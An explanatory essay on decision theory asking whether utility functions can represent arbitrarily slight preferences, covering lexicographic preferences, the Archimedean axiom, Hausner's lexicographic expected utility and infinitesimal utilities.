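# Can a utility function represent arbitrarily slight preferences between near-identical outcomes?

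## Preference, utility and the meanings of "arbitrarily slight"

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Economists use such functions to treat choice as the maximisation of a quantity, and decision theorists use them to work out what a consistent person would choose when the results are uncertain. Utility functions seem to represent large preferences, such as health over illness, without difficulty. It is less obvious that they can also represent a person's preferences between nearly identical outcomes when those preferences can be as slight as one likes.

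Here, an outcome is anything a preference ranks, such as a state of the world, a prize or a written answer. Two outcomes are near-duplicates when they differ very little in their describable features. Near-duplicates can still differ greatly in value, as when two lottery tickets are one digit apart but only one is worth a million.

### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat a person's preferences as her answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of outcomes x and y, she has three possible replies: she prefers x, she prefers y, or she regards the two as equally desirable. The last reply, indifference, is a definite judgement, which is different from having no view.

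Her answers form a weak order if they are complete and transitive. They are complete if she has an answer for every pair. They are transitive if, whenever she says x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, she also says x is at least as good as z. "Weak" means only that the order allows ties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A utility representation of her ranking is any assignment of real numbers in which one outcome has a higher number than another exactly when she prefers it. For example, Amsterdam could be 1, Bangkok 2 and Cardiff 3. If she were indifferent between Amsterdam and Bangkok, those two would need the same number. If she instead preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff while keeping her other two preferences, no assignment would work,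 because Amsterdam's number would have to be higher than Cardiff's, Cardiff's higher than Bangkok's, and Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's.

So a ranking must be a weak order to have a utility function, and when the number of outcomes is finite, that is also enough. Osborne and Rubinstein prove this by construction. They assign 1 to the outcomes that are worst or tied for worst, set those aside, assign 2 to the worst of what remains, and continue until no outcomes are left. Each group's number is one higher than that of the group just below it, whether the preference between them is slight or strong.

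An infinite list of outcomes needs a different method, because there may be no worst one to start from. Dean sketches one in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture proofs: go down the list and give each new outcome a number that fits with those already assigned. If the new outcome ties with an earlier one, it takes the same number. If it ranks above all the earlier outcomes, it takes a number above the highest, and if it ranks below them all, a number below the lowest. If it falls between two adjacent earlier outcomes, it takes the midpoint of their numbers. Two different numbers always have a midpoint, however close they are, so there is always a number to assign. The method works only if the outcomes can be listed. Some infinite sets, such as the points on a line, are too large to list, and a weak order on such a set can lack a utility function, for reasons related to the number of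 its jumps (pairs with nothing strictly between them).

A weak order must be complete and transitive. Completeness is easier to accept for near-duplicates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, but the demand is more compelling when the options resemble each other, as investment portfolios do. Resemblance can, however, lead to violations of transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein put 36 comparisons between holiday packages to about 1,300 people, and only 15 per cent of the responses contained no violation of transitivity. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the same price, hotel and food, described in a different order. Almost everyone said they were indifferent between these two. Yet a quarter of the participants ranked the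 two descriptions differently against a third package, also in Paris, with slightly better food, a slightly worse hotel and a price $14 lower. People's actual preferences, then, often do not form a weak order, and the theory is easier to defend as an account of consistent preference than as a description of the preferences people report.

### Why order alone cannot express "slightly"

An ordinal utility function represents a ranking and nothing more. The order of its numbers matters, but the sizes of the gaps between them carry no information. The assignments (1, 2, 3), (0, 0.999, 1) and (0, 0.001, 1) all represent the traveller's ranking perfectly, as does any other assignment that keeps the order. Yet Bangkok seems almost as good as Cardiff on the second and hardly better than Amsterdam on the third. Osborne and Rubinstein state explicitly that their model can express "I prefer a to b"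 but cannot express "I slightly prefer a to b".

Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so the new numbers represent the same ranking, but the averages are now 3 and 5, and the second toss looks better.

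A claim that somebody's preference is slight therefore means nothing without a way to measure strength of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that social scientists should confine themselves to the order of preferences, because nobody had an accurate procedure for measuring quantities of pleasure. Strength of preference later came back into the theory through methods that do not require measuring pleasure. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1960) distinguishes several situations in which utilities with meaningful differences can arise, including one where the options involve chance and another where the choice itself is partly random.

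In economics, to have a "weak preference" for x over y is to regard x as at least as good as y, which includes being indifferent between them. A strict preference excludes indifference. Neither term refers to strength, so a slight preference is still a strict preference, however faint. Calling it weak would blur the difference between liking x a tiny bit more than y and not liking it more at all, which is the difference at issue here.

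### Measuring strength by gambles

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, measured preferences by the risks a person will take. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. This equals the gamble's expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

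If instead she insists on a chance of 999 in 1,000, her preference for Cardiff over Bangkok is slight in a definite sense. She will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of Amsterdam to exchange Bangkok for Cardiff, so the utility gap between Bangkok and Cardiff is a thousandth of the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

The method works for anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

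- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when she mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

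Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The Archimedean axiom, which is closely related to continuity, rules out differences in value that are infinitely small or infinitely large compared with others.

The resulting numbers are less arbitrary than ordinal ones, but we can still choose the zero and the unit, as with temperature. If we multiply the traveller's original utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 by four and add one, the new values of 1, 4 and 5 represent her preferences equally well. The gap between Bangkok and Cardiff grows from 1/4 to 1, but it is a quarter of the whole range on both scales. A preference is therefore slight only in comparison with another preference of the same person. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell whether her slight preference is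 smaller than somebody else's.

### Measuring strength by consistency of choice

The other measure uses repeated choices and needs no gambles. People who face the same pair several times do not always choose the same way, and they waver more when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, turns this into a formula. The probability that a person chooses x over y is

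P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in utility. Equal utilities give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a difference of 0.04 gives 51 per cent. One can also infer the difference from the observed frequency, P, as the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

This method requires many choices to detect a slight preference. In 100 choices, a true rate of 51 per cent is indistinguishable from a coin toss. It takes about 10,000 independent choices for the excess over one half to reach two standard errors, the usual rough standard for telling a real effect from luck.

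A preference can be very slight by one of the two measures and strong by the other. A person offered $10.01 or $10.00 will take the extra cent nearly every time if she reads the labels. If she does so 99 times in 100, the Bradley–Terry difference is about 4.6, which is large, and a choice between $10 and nothing would hardly look more decisive. But if she values such small sums in proportion to their size, her choices among gambles would show that the cent is worth about a thousandth of the difference between nothing and $10.01. The measures can differ because the consistency of her choices depends on how easily she can tell which option is better, as well as on how much better it is.

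### What "arbitrarily slight" can mean

With strength measurable, the phrase still has at least four senses, and they pose quite different problems for a utility function.

In the mildest sense, a person's preferences get smaller and smaller without there being a smallest one, and a utility function can represent them. Suppose that outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on get steadily better, and give outcome n the utility −1/n. The utilities are −1, −1/2, −1/3 and so on, rising towards zero without reaching it. The step from outcome n to the next is 1/(n(n + 1)), which is one half at the first outcome, 1/110 at the tenth and about a millionth at the thousandth. Every step is positive, so the function represents every preference, and no step is the smallest. The function can also represent preferences between gambles. Add an outcome that is better than all the others, with utility 0. Someone who ranks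 gambles by expected utility is then indifferent between outcome n and a gamble that gives her outcome 1 with probability 1/n and the best outcome otherwise. She satisfies all four axioms, even though some of her preferences are arbitrarily slight. This is possible because below any positive real number there is a smaller positive one.

A preference that is infinitely small relative to others is a different case. The standard example is lexicographic preference, in which a second consideration matters only when the first is exactly tied. With two goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* puts it, no amount of the second can then be traded for the first. No positive real number is infinitely small relative to another. A millionth is small next to 1, but a million of them add up to 1, and a gain of a millionth is worth a risk of losing 1 if the risk is low enough.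 Ordinal utility can hide this problem. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats, and a visitor who wants above all to sit far back and, within a row, far to the left. The utility 50r − c + 1, where r is the row and c the column, ranks all 2,000 seats correctly, but it doesn't show that no move to the left can make up for sitting a row further forward. The conflict with real-valued utility appears when the choices include gambles, or when the seats form a continuum.

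A difference may also be too small for the person to notice. The utilities still differ by an ordinary positive amount, but she prefers the outcome with the higher utility only if the gap exceeds some threshold, so a higher utility no longer guarantees preference. Her preferences then form a semiorder, in which indifference need not be transitive.

Finally, a preference may show only in how often someone picks x over y, say 51 times in 100, and not in any single choice. The Bradley–Terry model can assign this pattern a utility difference, but an imbalance that small may reflect a habit, such as reaching for the option on the left, rather than a preference.

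That doubt depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with choice or the disposition to choose, while most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that explains choice. A shopper who takes the nearer of two identical tins has chosen it, but few would say she judged it better.

Arbitrarily slight preferences between near-identical outcomes raise two questions. The mathematical question is whether a utility function can represent a given ranking and, if so, what kind. The other is whether preferences this slight should count at all, either as something a rational person may have and act on or as evidence of what she values. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a utility function can exactly represent a ranking that consists largely of whims, and a preference with a serious claim to be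 respected may be one that no real-valued function can represent.

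## Every outcome has a slightly better twin

Slight preferences can rule out a utility function if there are enough of them. Let each outcome be a pair (a, i), where a is the weight of a piece of gold in kilograms, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and i is 1 if the gold comes with a ribbon and 0 if not. A collector always prefers more gold, however small the difference, and cares about the ribbon only when two weights are exactly equal. She ranks (0.5, 1) above (0.5, 0), but ranks (0.5000001, 0) above both.

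This preference is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. It is also complete and transitive, and so a weak order. Every plain piece of gold forms a jump with its ribboned twin: an outcome strictly between them would need the same weight and a value of i between 0 and 1, and there is none. (Whether a ribbon is enough to make two outcomes out of one is a separate question.)

### Why no utility function exists

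Suppose that a function u gives every outcome a real number and ranks the outcomes exactly as the collector does.

1. For each weight a, she prefers the twin with the ribbon, so u(a, 0) is less than u(a, 1). The numbers strictly between these two form an open interval, which is not empty.
2. Now take a heavier weight b. She prefers (b, 0) to (a, 1), so u(a, 1) is less than u(b, 0). The whole interval for a therefore lies below the whole interval for b, and no two intervals overlap.
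3. Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, a ratio of whole numbers. Pick one rational from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different weights receive different rationals.
4. Every number from 0 to 1 now has a rational of its own. But one can arrange all the rationals in a list, and nobody can do the same for the numbers from 0 to 1. Given any list of decimals, we can write down a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, and this decimal is missing from the list. There are too few rationals, so u cannot exist.

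In *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, Gorno and Monteiro (2025) use this argument for lexicographic preferences over all the points of a square.

A fainter preference for ribbons would not help, because the proof does not depend on the size of the intervals. All the utilities lie between u(0, 0) and u(1, 1). At most nine separate intervals can each take up more than a tenth of that range, at most 999 can each take up more than a thousandth, and so on. Any interval of positive length exceeds some such fraction, so one could list all the intervals, starting with the largest. A utility function can therefore represent infinitely many slight preferences, but only as many as can be listed. For example, a function that ranks all the weights correctly can also separate the twins at every rational weight, but not at every weight.

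Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complains that finance textbooks treat completeness and transitivity as enough to guarantee a utility function, which is false even with only one good. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example in which each outcome is a number between −1 and 1. Someone prefers whichever number is further from zero and, if two are equally far, prefers the positive one, so each positive number is the slightly better twin of its negative.

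### Which rankings have a utility function

According to the order-density theorem, a weak order has a utility function exactly when some countable set of outcomes, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, is order-dense. A set is order-dense if, whenever someone prefers x to y, it contains an outcome z that is no better than x and no worse than y. This z may be x or y itself.

Fishburn, who proves the theorem, regrets that the condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation, but it is easy to apply to the collector. Nothing lies strictly between a plain piece of gold and its ribboned twin, so the benchmark for that pair must be one of the two. Every pair therefore needs its own benchmark, and there are uncountably many pairs. Knoblauch (2003) uses this argument in *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* to reach the same result for almost the same set of outcomes.

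For rankings without ties, *Separable linear orders and universality* (2016) splits the condition into two parts. The ranking must have at most countably many jumps, and it must be separable, which means, roughly, that some countable set has a member strictly between any two outcomes that do not form a jump. The collector's ranking is separable, because there is a rational weight between any two different weights, so it fails only because it has uncountably many jumps. The literature contains repeated claims that separability alone is enough, and the paper gives a ranking of twins as a counterexample.

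Having no jumps is not enough either. Suppose the ribbon can have any length from 0 to 1 metre, and the collector prefers a longer one when the weights are equal. Between any two lengths there is a third, so the ranking no longer has jumps. But the four-step proof still works if we compare the longest ribbon with none at each weight. This time the ranking is not separable.

The mathematics goes back to Georg Cantor, who showed in the 1890s that every countable ranking with no ties, no jumps and no best or worst member has the same order as the rational numbers. Mathematicians still use the result under his name, as in *The Borel monadic theory of order is decidable* (2024). In *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, Mandler (2020) credits the theorem about utility to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and the economist Gerard Debreu in 1954. Debreu also made lexicographic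 preference the standard example of a ranking that has no utility function.

### Countable outcomes and grids

If gold came only in rational weights, Dean's method of midpoints would give the collector a utility function, and there is also a formula for one. List the outcomes in any order as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let

u(x) = the sum of 2^(−k) over every k for which x_k ranks below x.

The sum never exceeds 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. If the collector prefers x to y, then y and everything below y are also below x, so the utility of x is higher by at least 2^(−k), where k is y's place on the list. In a ranking with ties, tied outcomes would have the same outcomes below them and so the same utility.

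The twins' utilities differ by exactly 2^(−k), since no outcome ranks between them. If (0.5, 0) is tenth on the list, the ribbon adds 1/1,024 to its utility, and if it is thirtieth, about a billionth. These amounts depend only on the order in which we happened to write the list.

A small change to the formula also proves that a countable order-dense set is enough for a utility function. We list the benchmarks instead of the outcomes, and give each outcome the sum over the benchmarks that rank below it, plus a second sum over those that rank below it or tie with it. If someone prefers x to y, there is a benchmark z between them. If z ranks below x, it counts towards x's first sum but not y's. If z ties with x, it counts towards x's second sum but not y's. Either way, x gets the higher number.

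A much simpler formula works when there are finitely many outcomes. If the collector's scales read to the nearest gram, a can be 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, which makes 2,002 outcomes. The utility a + 0.0005i represents her ranking exactly, because a ribbon adds half as much utility as another gram of gold. Any bonus greater than 0 and less than 0.001 also works. A bonus of 0.01 is too large, because it gives (0.495, 1) a utility of 0.505, above the 0.500 of (0.500, 0), although the second piece contains five more grams of gold.

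On the continuum, a + 0.01i fails because of the same pair, and reducing the bonus does not fix it. For any positive bonus, a piece of gold without a ribbon can be heavier than one with a ribbon by half the bonus, and the formula wrongly ranks the heavier piece lower. A smaller bonus does make the errors harder to find. With a bonus of a billionth, the formula is wrong only when two weights differ by a microgram or less.

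### Continuity

Economists who work with continuous quantities usually assume continuity, which is easier to interpret than order-density. A preference is continuous if, whenever someone prefers x to y, she also prefers every outcome close enough to x to every outcome close enough to y. As Fishburn puts it, the idea is that outcomes that are not very different should have utilities that are close together.

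Debreu's continuity theorem states that a complete, transitive and continuous preference over outcomes described by finitely many real numbers has a continuous utility function. The theorem also holds for more abstract sets of outcomes. *Existence of continuous euclidean embeddings for a weak class of orders* (2015) lists several sufficient conditions, including second-countability, which means that every open region can be built by combining regions from one countable collection. The collector's outcomes meet this condition because they are points on two line segments in a plane.

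Her preference, however, is not continuous. She prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), but if we add any gold to the plain piece, however little, she prefers the plain piece. The enlarged piece can be as close as we like to (0.5, 0), and she will still prefer it to (0.5, 1). Debreu's continuity theorem therefore does not apply to her preference.

Continuity is sufficient for a utility function but not necessary, as Fishburn notes in *Ordinal measurement*. Someone might rank exactly half a kilogram of gold above every other amount and otherwise prefer more to less. He would prefer 0.5 kg to 0.9 kg but 0.9 kg to 0.5001 kg, so his preference is discontinuous. It still has a utility function, which assigns 2 to half a kilogram and assigns every other amount its weight in kilograms. His preference is discontinuous at only one weight, whereas the collector's is discontinuous at every weight.

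Continuity is useful in practice because a continuous utility function reaches a maximum on a suitably limited set, such as the goods a consumer can afford, so the consumer has a best choice. It is less clear that reason requires continuity. Knoblauch reports an argument that a reasonable individual's preferences cannot be lexicographic, since reasonable preferences should have a utility function. She replies that the argument does not work for groups. In her example, a senior executive makes each choice unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes it to the next in line. If the senior executive cares only about gold and her deputy only about ribbons, each has a simple utility function, but together they have exactly the collector's preference. The argument seems weak for individuals too. The collector can answer every question about her preferences without contradicting herself, and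 calling her unreasonable because no utility function represents those preferences assumes the point in dispute.

Her preference is not complicated, either. John Chipman proposed in 1960 to represent a preference by an ordered series of utility functions, in which the first one that distinguishes two outcomes decides between them. The collector needs only two, the weight and then the ribbon. Mandler concludes that whether a preference has a utility function is a poor test of how concisely one can describe it. (Some other rankings are much harder to describe and, according to Varma, need uncountably many numbers for each outcome.)

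One can also keep a single number for each outcome by using a number system other than the reals. Rizza studies utility functions whose values violate the Archimedean property. In such a system, the collector's utility can be a + εi, where ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

### Agents that distinguish finitely many states

No one can tell uncountably many weights apart. Scales that read to the nearest gram distinguish 1,001 of them, and scales with 64-bit readings distinguish at most 2^64, so in practice the collector always has a utility function. Her choices could never show that she lacks one. The formula fits any finite record of choices that agree with her ranking if the bonus for a ribbon is half the smallest non-zero difference in weight between two pieces compared in that record. On this view, the impossibility is an artefact of treating weight as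 a continuum.

Mandler's work on decision procedures gives this view some support. He models an agent who goes through yes-or-no criteria in order and stops at the first one that separates the options. Eleven such criteria are enough to rank all 2,002 outcomes on the one-gram grid. On the continuum, the collector could ask of each rational number in turn whether a piece weighs at least that much. If two pieces differed in weight, she would eventually reach a number that separated them. But if their weights were equal, she would have to go through infinitely many criteria before she could turn to the ribbon, which Mandler regards as infeasible. She could act on her preference for ribbons only if she knew in some other way that the weights were equal, for instance because someone offered her the same piece with and without a ribbon.

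Idealised theories use the continuum for good reasons. Economists treat money and goods as continuous so that they can discuss rates of exchange and small changes in price without first choosing a smallest unit. If they used a grid, some of their results would depend on its spacing, as the collector's formula does. The bonus for a ribbon has to be below 0.001 if the scales read to the nearest gram, and below 0.000001 if they read to the nearest milligram. As the scales improve, the bonus shrinks towards zero, and at zero the preference for ribbons disappears from the formula. The bonus therefore reflects the precision of the scales rather than anything about the collector, who would not give up any amount of gold for a ribbon.

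If we only want to rank outcomes that people can tell apart, the artefact view seems right, and the missing utility function does no harm. The view is harder to defend when the sizes of utilities matter, as they do in choices between gambles. A probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so even a person with only a few possible outcomes faces a continuum of gambles. If the collector would not accept any risk, however small, of losing her gold to get a ribbon, then real-valued expected utility cannot represent her preferences even when there are only three outcomes (the gold with a ribbon, the gold without one, and nothing). Her preferences call for a lexicographic version of expected utility.

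## A preference too slight to justify any risk

The conflict between gambles and real-valued utility also arises in examples other than gold and ribbons. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, describes someone who prefers green socks to otherwise identical red ones, but would take the red pair if it came with any chance of immortality, however small. The essay objects to the Archimedean axiom because, on a harsh reading, the axiom forbids anyone to prefer the green socks unless they would sacrifice some small probability of immortality to get them.

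### Measuring a preference by the risk it justifies

We can measure an ordinary shopper's preference for green socks as we did the traveller's for Cardiff, by finding the probability p at which she is indifferent between green socks for certain and a gamble that gives her G with probability p and red socks otherwise. (Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, a step that *Measure of Morality* (2025) uses in proving the expected utility theorem.) Since she is indifferent, the two options have the same expected utility:

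u(x+) = p × u(G) + (1 − p) × u(x).

Subtracting u(x) from both sides and dividing by u(G) − u(x) gives

p = (u(x+) − u(x)) / (u(G) − u(x)).

So p is the size of her preference for green over red, as a fraction of her preference for immortality over red socks.

Suppose p is 0.000001. If red socks have utility 0 and immortality has utility 1, green socks have utility 0.000001. A shop offers a free ticket with every red pair. If the ticket has one chance in 500,000 of winning immortality, the red pair has an expected utility of 0.000002, twice that of the green pair, and she takes it. If the chance is one in two million, the red pair's expected utility is only 0.0000005, and she keeps the green socks. Her preference for green therefore justifies a risk of up to one in a million of missing out on immortality.

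Few people have an intuition for chances that small, but we can measure the preference in two stages. Suppose green socks are exactly as good for her as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a holiday, and the holiday is exactly as good as a one-in-a-thousand chance of immortality. In both gambles, she gets red socks if she loses. By independence, we can replace the holiday in the first gamble with the second gamble, so green socks are as good for her as a one-in-a-million chance of immortality.

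### Why no real number will do

The person in the example has no such p. Suppose a real-valued utility function represented her choices between gambles. She prefers green socks to red and immortality to both, so the formula gives a p greater than 0. A gamble with only half that chance of immortality would then be worse for her than green socks, yet she prefers every such gamble to green socks. And p cannot be 0, because green and red socks would then have the same utility and she would be indifferent between them.

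Her preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. When someone prefers G to x+ and x+ to x, the axiom requires that some gamble between G and x, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, is better than x+ and that another is worse. For her, no such gamble is worse than x+. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, restate the general result that if preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence, a real-valued expected utility represents them exactly when the Archimedean axiom holds. No such utility can therefore represent her preferences.

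Dropping averages and requiring only a function that ranks the lotteries correctly does not help. If her preferences satisfy independence, she ranks lotteries by their chance of immortality and, when those chances are equal, by their chance of green socks. For every chance of immortality below 1, the chance of green socks can still vary over an interval. This is the same structure as pieces of gold with ribbons of every length, so for the same reason no utility function represents her ranking.

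### Expected utility with more than one number

In the early 1950s, Melvin Hausner generalized expected utility theory by dropping the continuity axiom. According to his theorem, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states it, a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when a lexicographic expected utility represents them. This kind of utility assigns each outcome a list of real numbers. A lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' lists, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger number at the first position where the lists differ. If continuity also holds, one number per outcome is enough, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

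The sock owner needs two numbers, one for the prize and one for the colour. Red socks get (0, 0), green socks (0, 1) and immortality (1, 0). Three lotteries show how the comparison works:

| Lottery | Expected prize | Expected colour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% immortality, 80% red socks | 0.2 | 0 |
| 20% immortality, 80% green socks | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 20.0001% immortality, otherwise red socks | 0.200001 | 0 |

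She prefers the lottery in the middle row to the one above it, because the chances of immortality are equal and the socks are better. She prefers the lottery in the bottom row to both.

These numbers are partly arbitrary, as ordinary utilities are. McCarthy and colleagues show that we may rescale each component by a positive factor, shift its zero, and add any multiple of a higher component to a lower one. Immortality could therefore be (1, −5) instead of (1, 0) without changing any of her preferences, so its colour score has no meaning on its own. Differences within the colour component do have a meaning, so one infinitely slight preference can be larger than another. For example, if she likes turquoise socks exactly as much as an even chance of green or red ones, turquoise lies halfway between green and red.

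We can also define "infinitely slight" without assigning any numbers. McCarthy and colleagues call one preference infinitesimal relative to another if even the smallest chance of satisfying the larger one outweighs an almost certain chance of satisfying the smaller. The sock owner's preference for green socks over red is infinitesimal relative to her preference for immortality over red socks, because for every q above 0, she prefers a lottery that gives her immortality with probability q and red socks otherwise to one that gives her red socks with probability q and green socks otherwise.

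Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility, but Nakamura credits Hausner with first extending their theory this way and notes that Hausner's axioms allow infinitely many components. In *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), Fishburn gave a simpler derivation, which sorts preferences into classes of comparable size and orders the components by class. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a representation directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for preferences that are continuous within one set of options and incommensurable with those outside it. This roughly describes someone who gambles normally when socks are at stake but not when immortality is. Fishburn and LaValle (1998) extended the theory to cases where the probabilities are not given and must be derived from the person's own preferences. McCarthy and colleagues also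 dropped completeness. Their representation uses several lexicographic lists at once, and one lottery is at least as good as another only if it is so on every list.

### Infinitesimal utilities

One number per outcome is enough if we again allow infinitesimals, such as the ε in the collector's utility a + εi. Red socks get 0, green socks ε and immortality 1, so a lottery with a chance g of immortality and h of green socks has the expected utility g + hε. As Rizza points out, we can convert any utility function with a finite list of real components into one with infinitesimals, and any positive infinitesimal will serve as ε.

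In this system, the formula for p works again and gives p = ε, so green socks are exactly as good as an infinitesimal chance of immortality. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes the same choice for theories in which some options have infinite value. They must either abandon continuity or state it so that probabilities may be infinitesimal. Allowing infinitesimal probabilities keeps the wording of the axiom but has little bearing on the sock owner's choices, because coins, dice and raffle tickets have real-valued probabilities, and she takes the gamble at every positive real probability.

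Far more elaborate hierarchies are possible. Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, use values such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², in which ε² is infinitesimal even compared with ε. One value is greater than another if the first non-zero coefficient of their difference is positive. They prove that number systems of this kind can represent any complete preferences over gambles that meet a coherence condition, provided that the gambles can be added together and rescaled.

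### Imitating the preference with real numbers

An ordinary utility function can come very close. Call the prize component u1 and the colour component u2, and combine them as

u1 + u2/a,

where a is a large number. Green socks then have the utility 1/a. If a is a million, this is exactly the utility function of the ordinary shopper.

For any finite set of lotteries, some value of a gives the same ranking as the sock owner's. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between the expected prize components of any two lotteries in the set, and let D be the largest difference between their expected colour components. Any a greater than D/d works. When two lotteries differ in their chance of immortality, their prize components differ by at least d, and the colour term can shift the comparison by at most D/a, which is less than d. When the chances are equal, only the colour term is left, and dividing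 it by a does not change its order. For example, if all the probabilities are whole percentages, d is at least 0.01 and D is at most 1, so any a above 100 is large enough. With chances in steps of one in ten million, a must exceed ten million.

Any given pair of lotteries has a large enough a, but no single a works for all pairs. For any a, the formula assigns a utility of 1/(2a) to a gamble that gives her immortality with probability 1/(2a) and red socks otherwise. That is half the utility of green socks, yet she prefers the gamble.

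As with the collector, no finite record of the shopper's choices could show whether her preference is infinitely slight or merely very slight, because a shopper with a small enough p would have made the same choices. If she gave up her preferred colour for a one-in-a-billion chance of immortality, we know only that her p, if she has one, is at most a billionth. The answer therefore depends on her judgement, and most people's judgements about socks may not be definite enough to provide one.

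### Whether exact ties ever happen

A more practical objection is that infinitely slight preferences would never make any difference. The sock owner can choose by colour only if both options give her exactly the same chance of immortality. But reaching for the green pair takes her to a different shelf, and perhaps to the till a second later, either of which could slightly change that chance. If the difference can take any value in a continuous range, the probability that it is exactly zero is zero, and even a difference of one part in a trillion trillion outweighs the colour. Deciding also takes time that she could spend improving her chance of immortality, so it seems better for her to stop caring about colour altogether.

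The first part of this argument rests on a confusion between an action's true effects and the effects she expects. The shelves may well differ slightly, but she does not know which one the difference favours. If all her evidence about immortality applies equally to both pairs, their expected prize components are exactly equal, however noisy the world is. The noise breaks the tie only if she has some reason, however faint, to think it favours one side.

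Some ties in probability do not depend on ignorance. Suppose that a thousand people each receive socks in a colour of their choice and one ticket in a fair draw for G. Each person's chance of winning G is exactly one in a thousand, whichever colour they choose. Probabilities in such discrete problems are ratios of whole numbers, and they are often equal.

Game theory produces a different kind of tie. In *Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel note that ordinary expected utility ignores whatever would happen in an event of probability zero. Two acts that differ only in such an event tie exactly, even if one would turn out better if the event occurred. Such ties are common in games because in many equilibria the players assign zero probability to moves they don't expect. Forbidding zero probabilities would exclude those equilibria, so the paper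 uses a second level of probabilities to break the ties. An agent who discarded every level below the first would have no reason to choose the better act.

The time and effort of deciding are a good reason not to spend long on the colour of socks, but not a reason to be indifferent to it. *VNM expected utility theory* describes someone bidding in the last seconds of two simultaneous online auctions for socks. If time runs out before she has found any difference in her chance of immortality, she may as well bid for the colour she likes, which takes no longer than picking an auction at random. But she has to distinguish having no evidence of a difference from having evidence of a very small one, because if she rounded small losses of probability down to zero, they could add up over many choices.

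How often ties occur depends on what G is. Almost anything a person does might affect how long she lives, so ties in her chance of immortality are probably rare, as the essay on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concedes. If G is the prize in a raffle drawn on Friday, nothing she does on Saturday can affect her chance of having won, so all her options that day tie exactly. The essay suggests applying the axioms to one context at a time. A utility function for a context that includes immortality need only represent preferences strong enough to matter on that scale, and another function can represent her tastes in socks and ice cream.

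The noise argument is stronger as evidence about actual people. Someone who crosses a busy road because the shop on the other side sells green socks has accepted a small risk to her life to get the colour she prefers. Even if she says that life is infinitely more important, her choice suggests that her p is positive.

### Exploitation and the case for the axiom

The sock owner is not vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that decision theorists often use to argue that a pattern of preference is irrational. She accepts a trade only if it gives her a lottery at least as good as the one she has. Her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers more money to less, no series of such trades can leave her with the same goods and less money. Independence extends this protection to plans in which later trades depend on chance events.

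The statistician Bruno de Finetti called preferences coherent if they can't commit a person to a combination of exchanges that is certain to lose at least some fixed amount. In a more general result, Pedersen and Alexander adapt this requirement and show that non-Archimedean preferences can satisfy it. So avoiding a sure loss doesn't require real-valued utilities.

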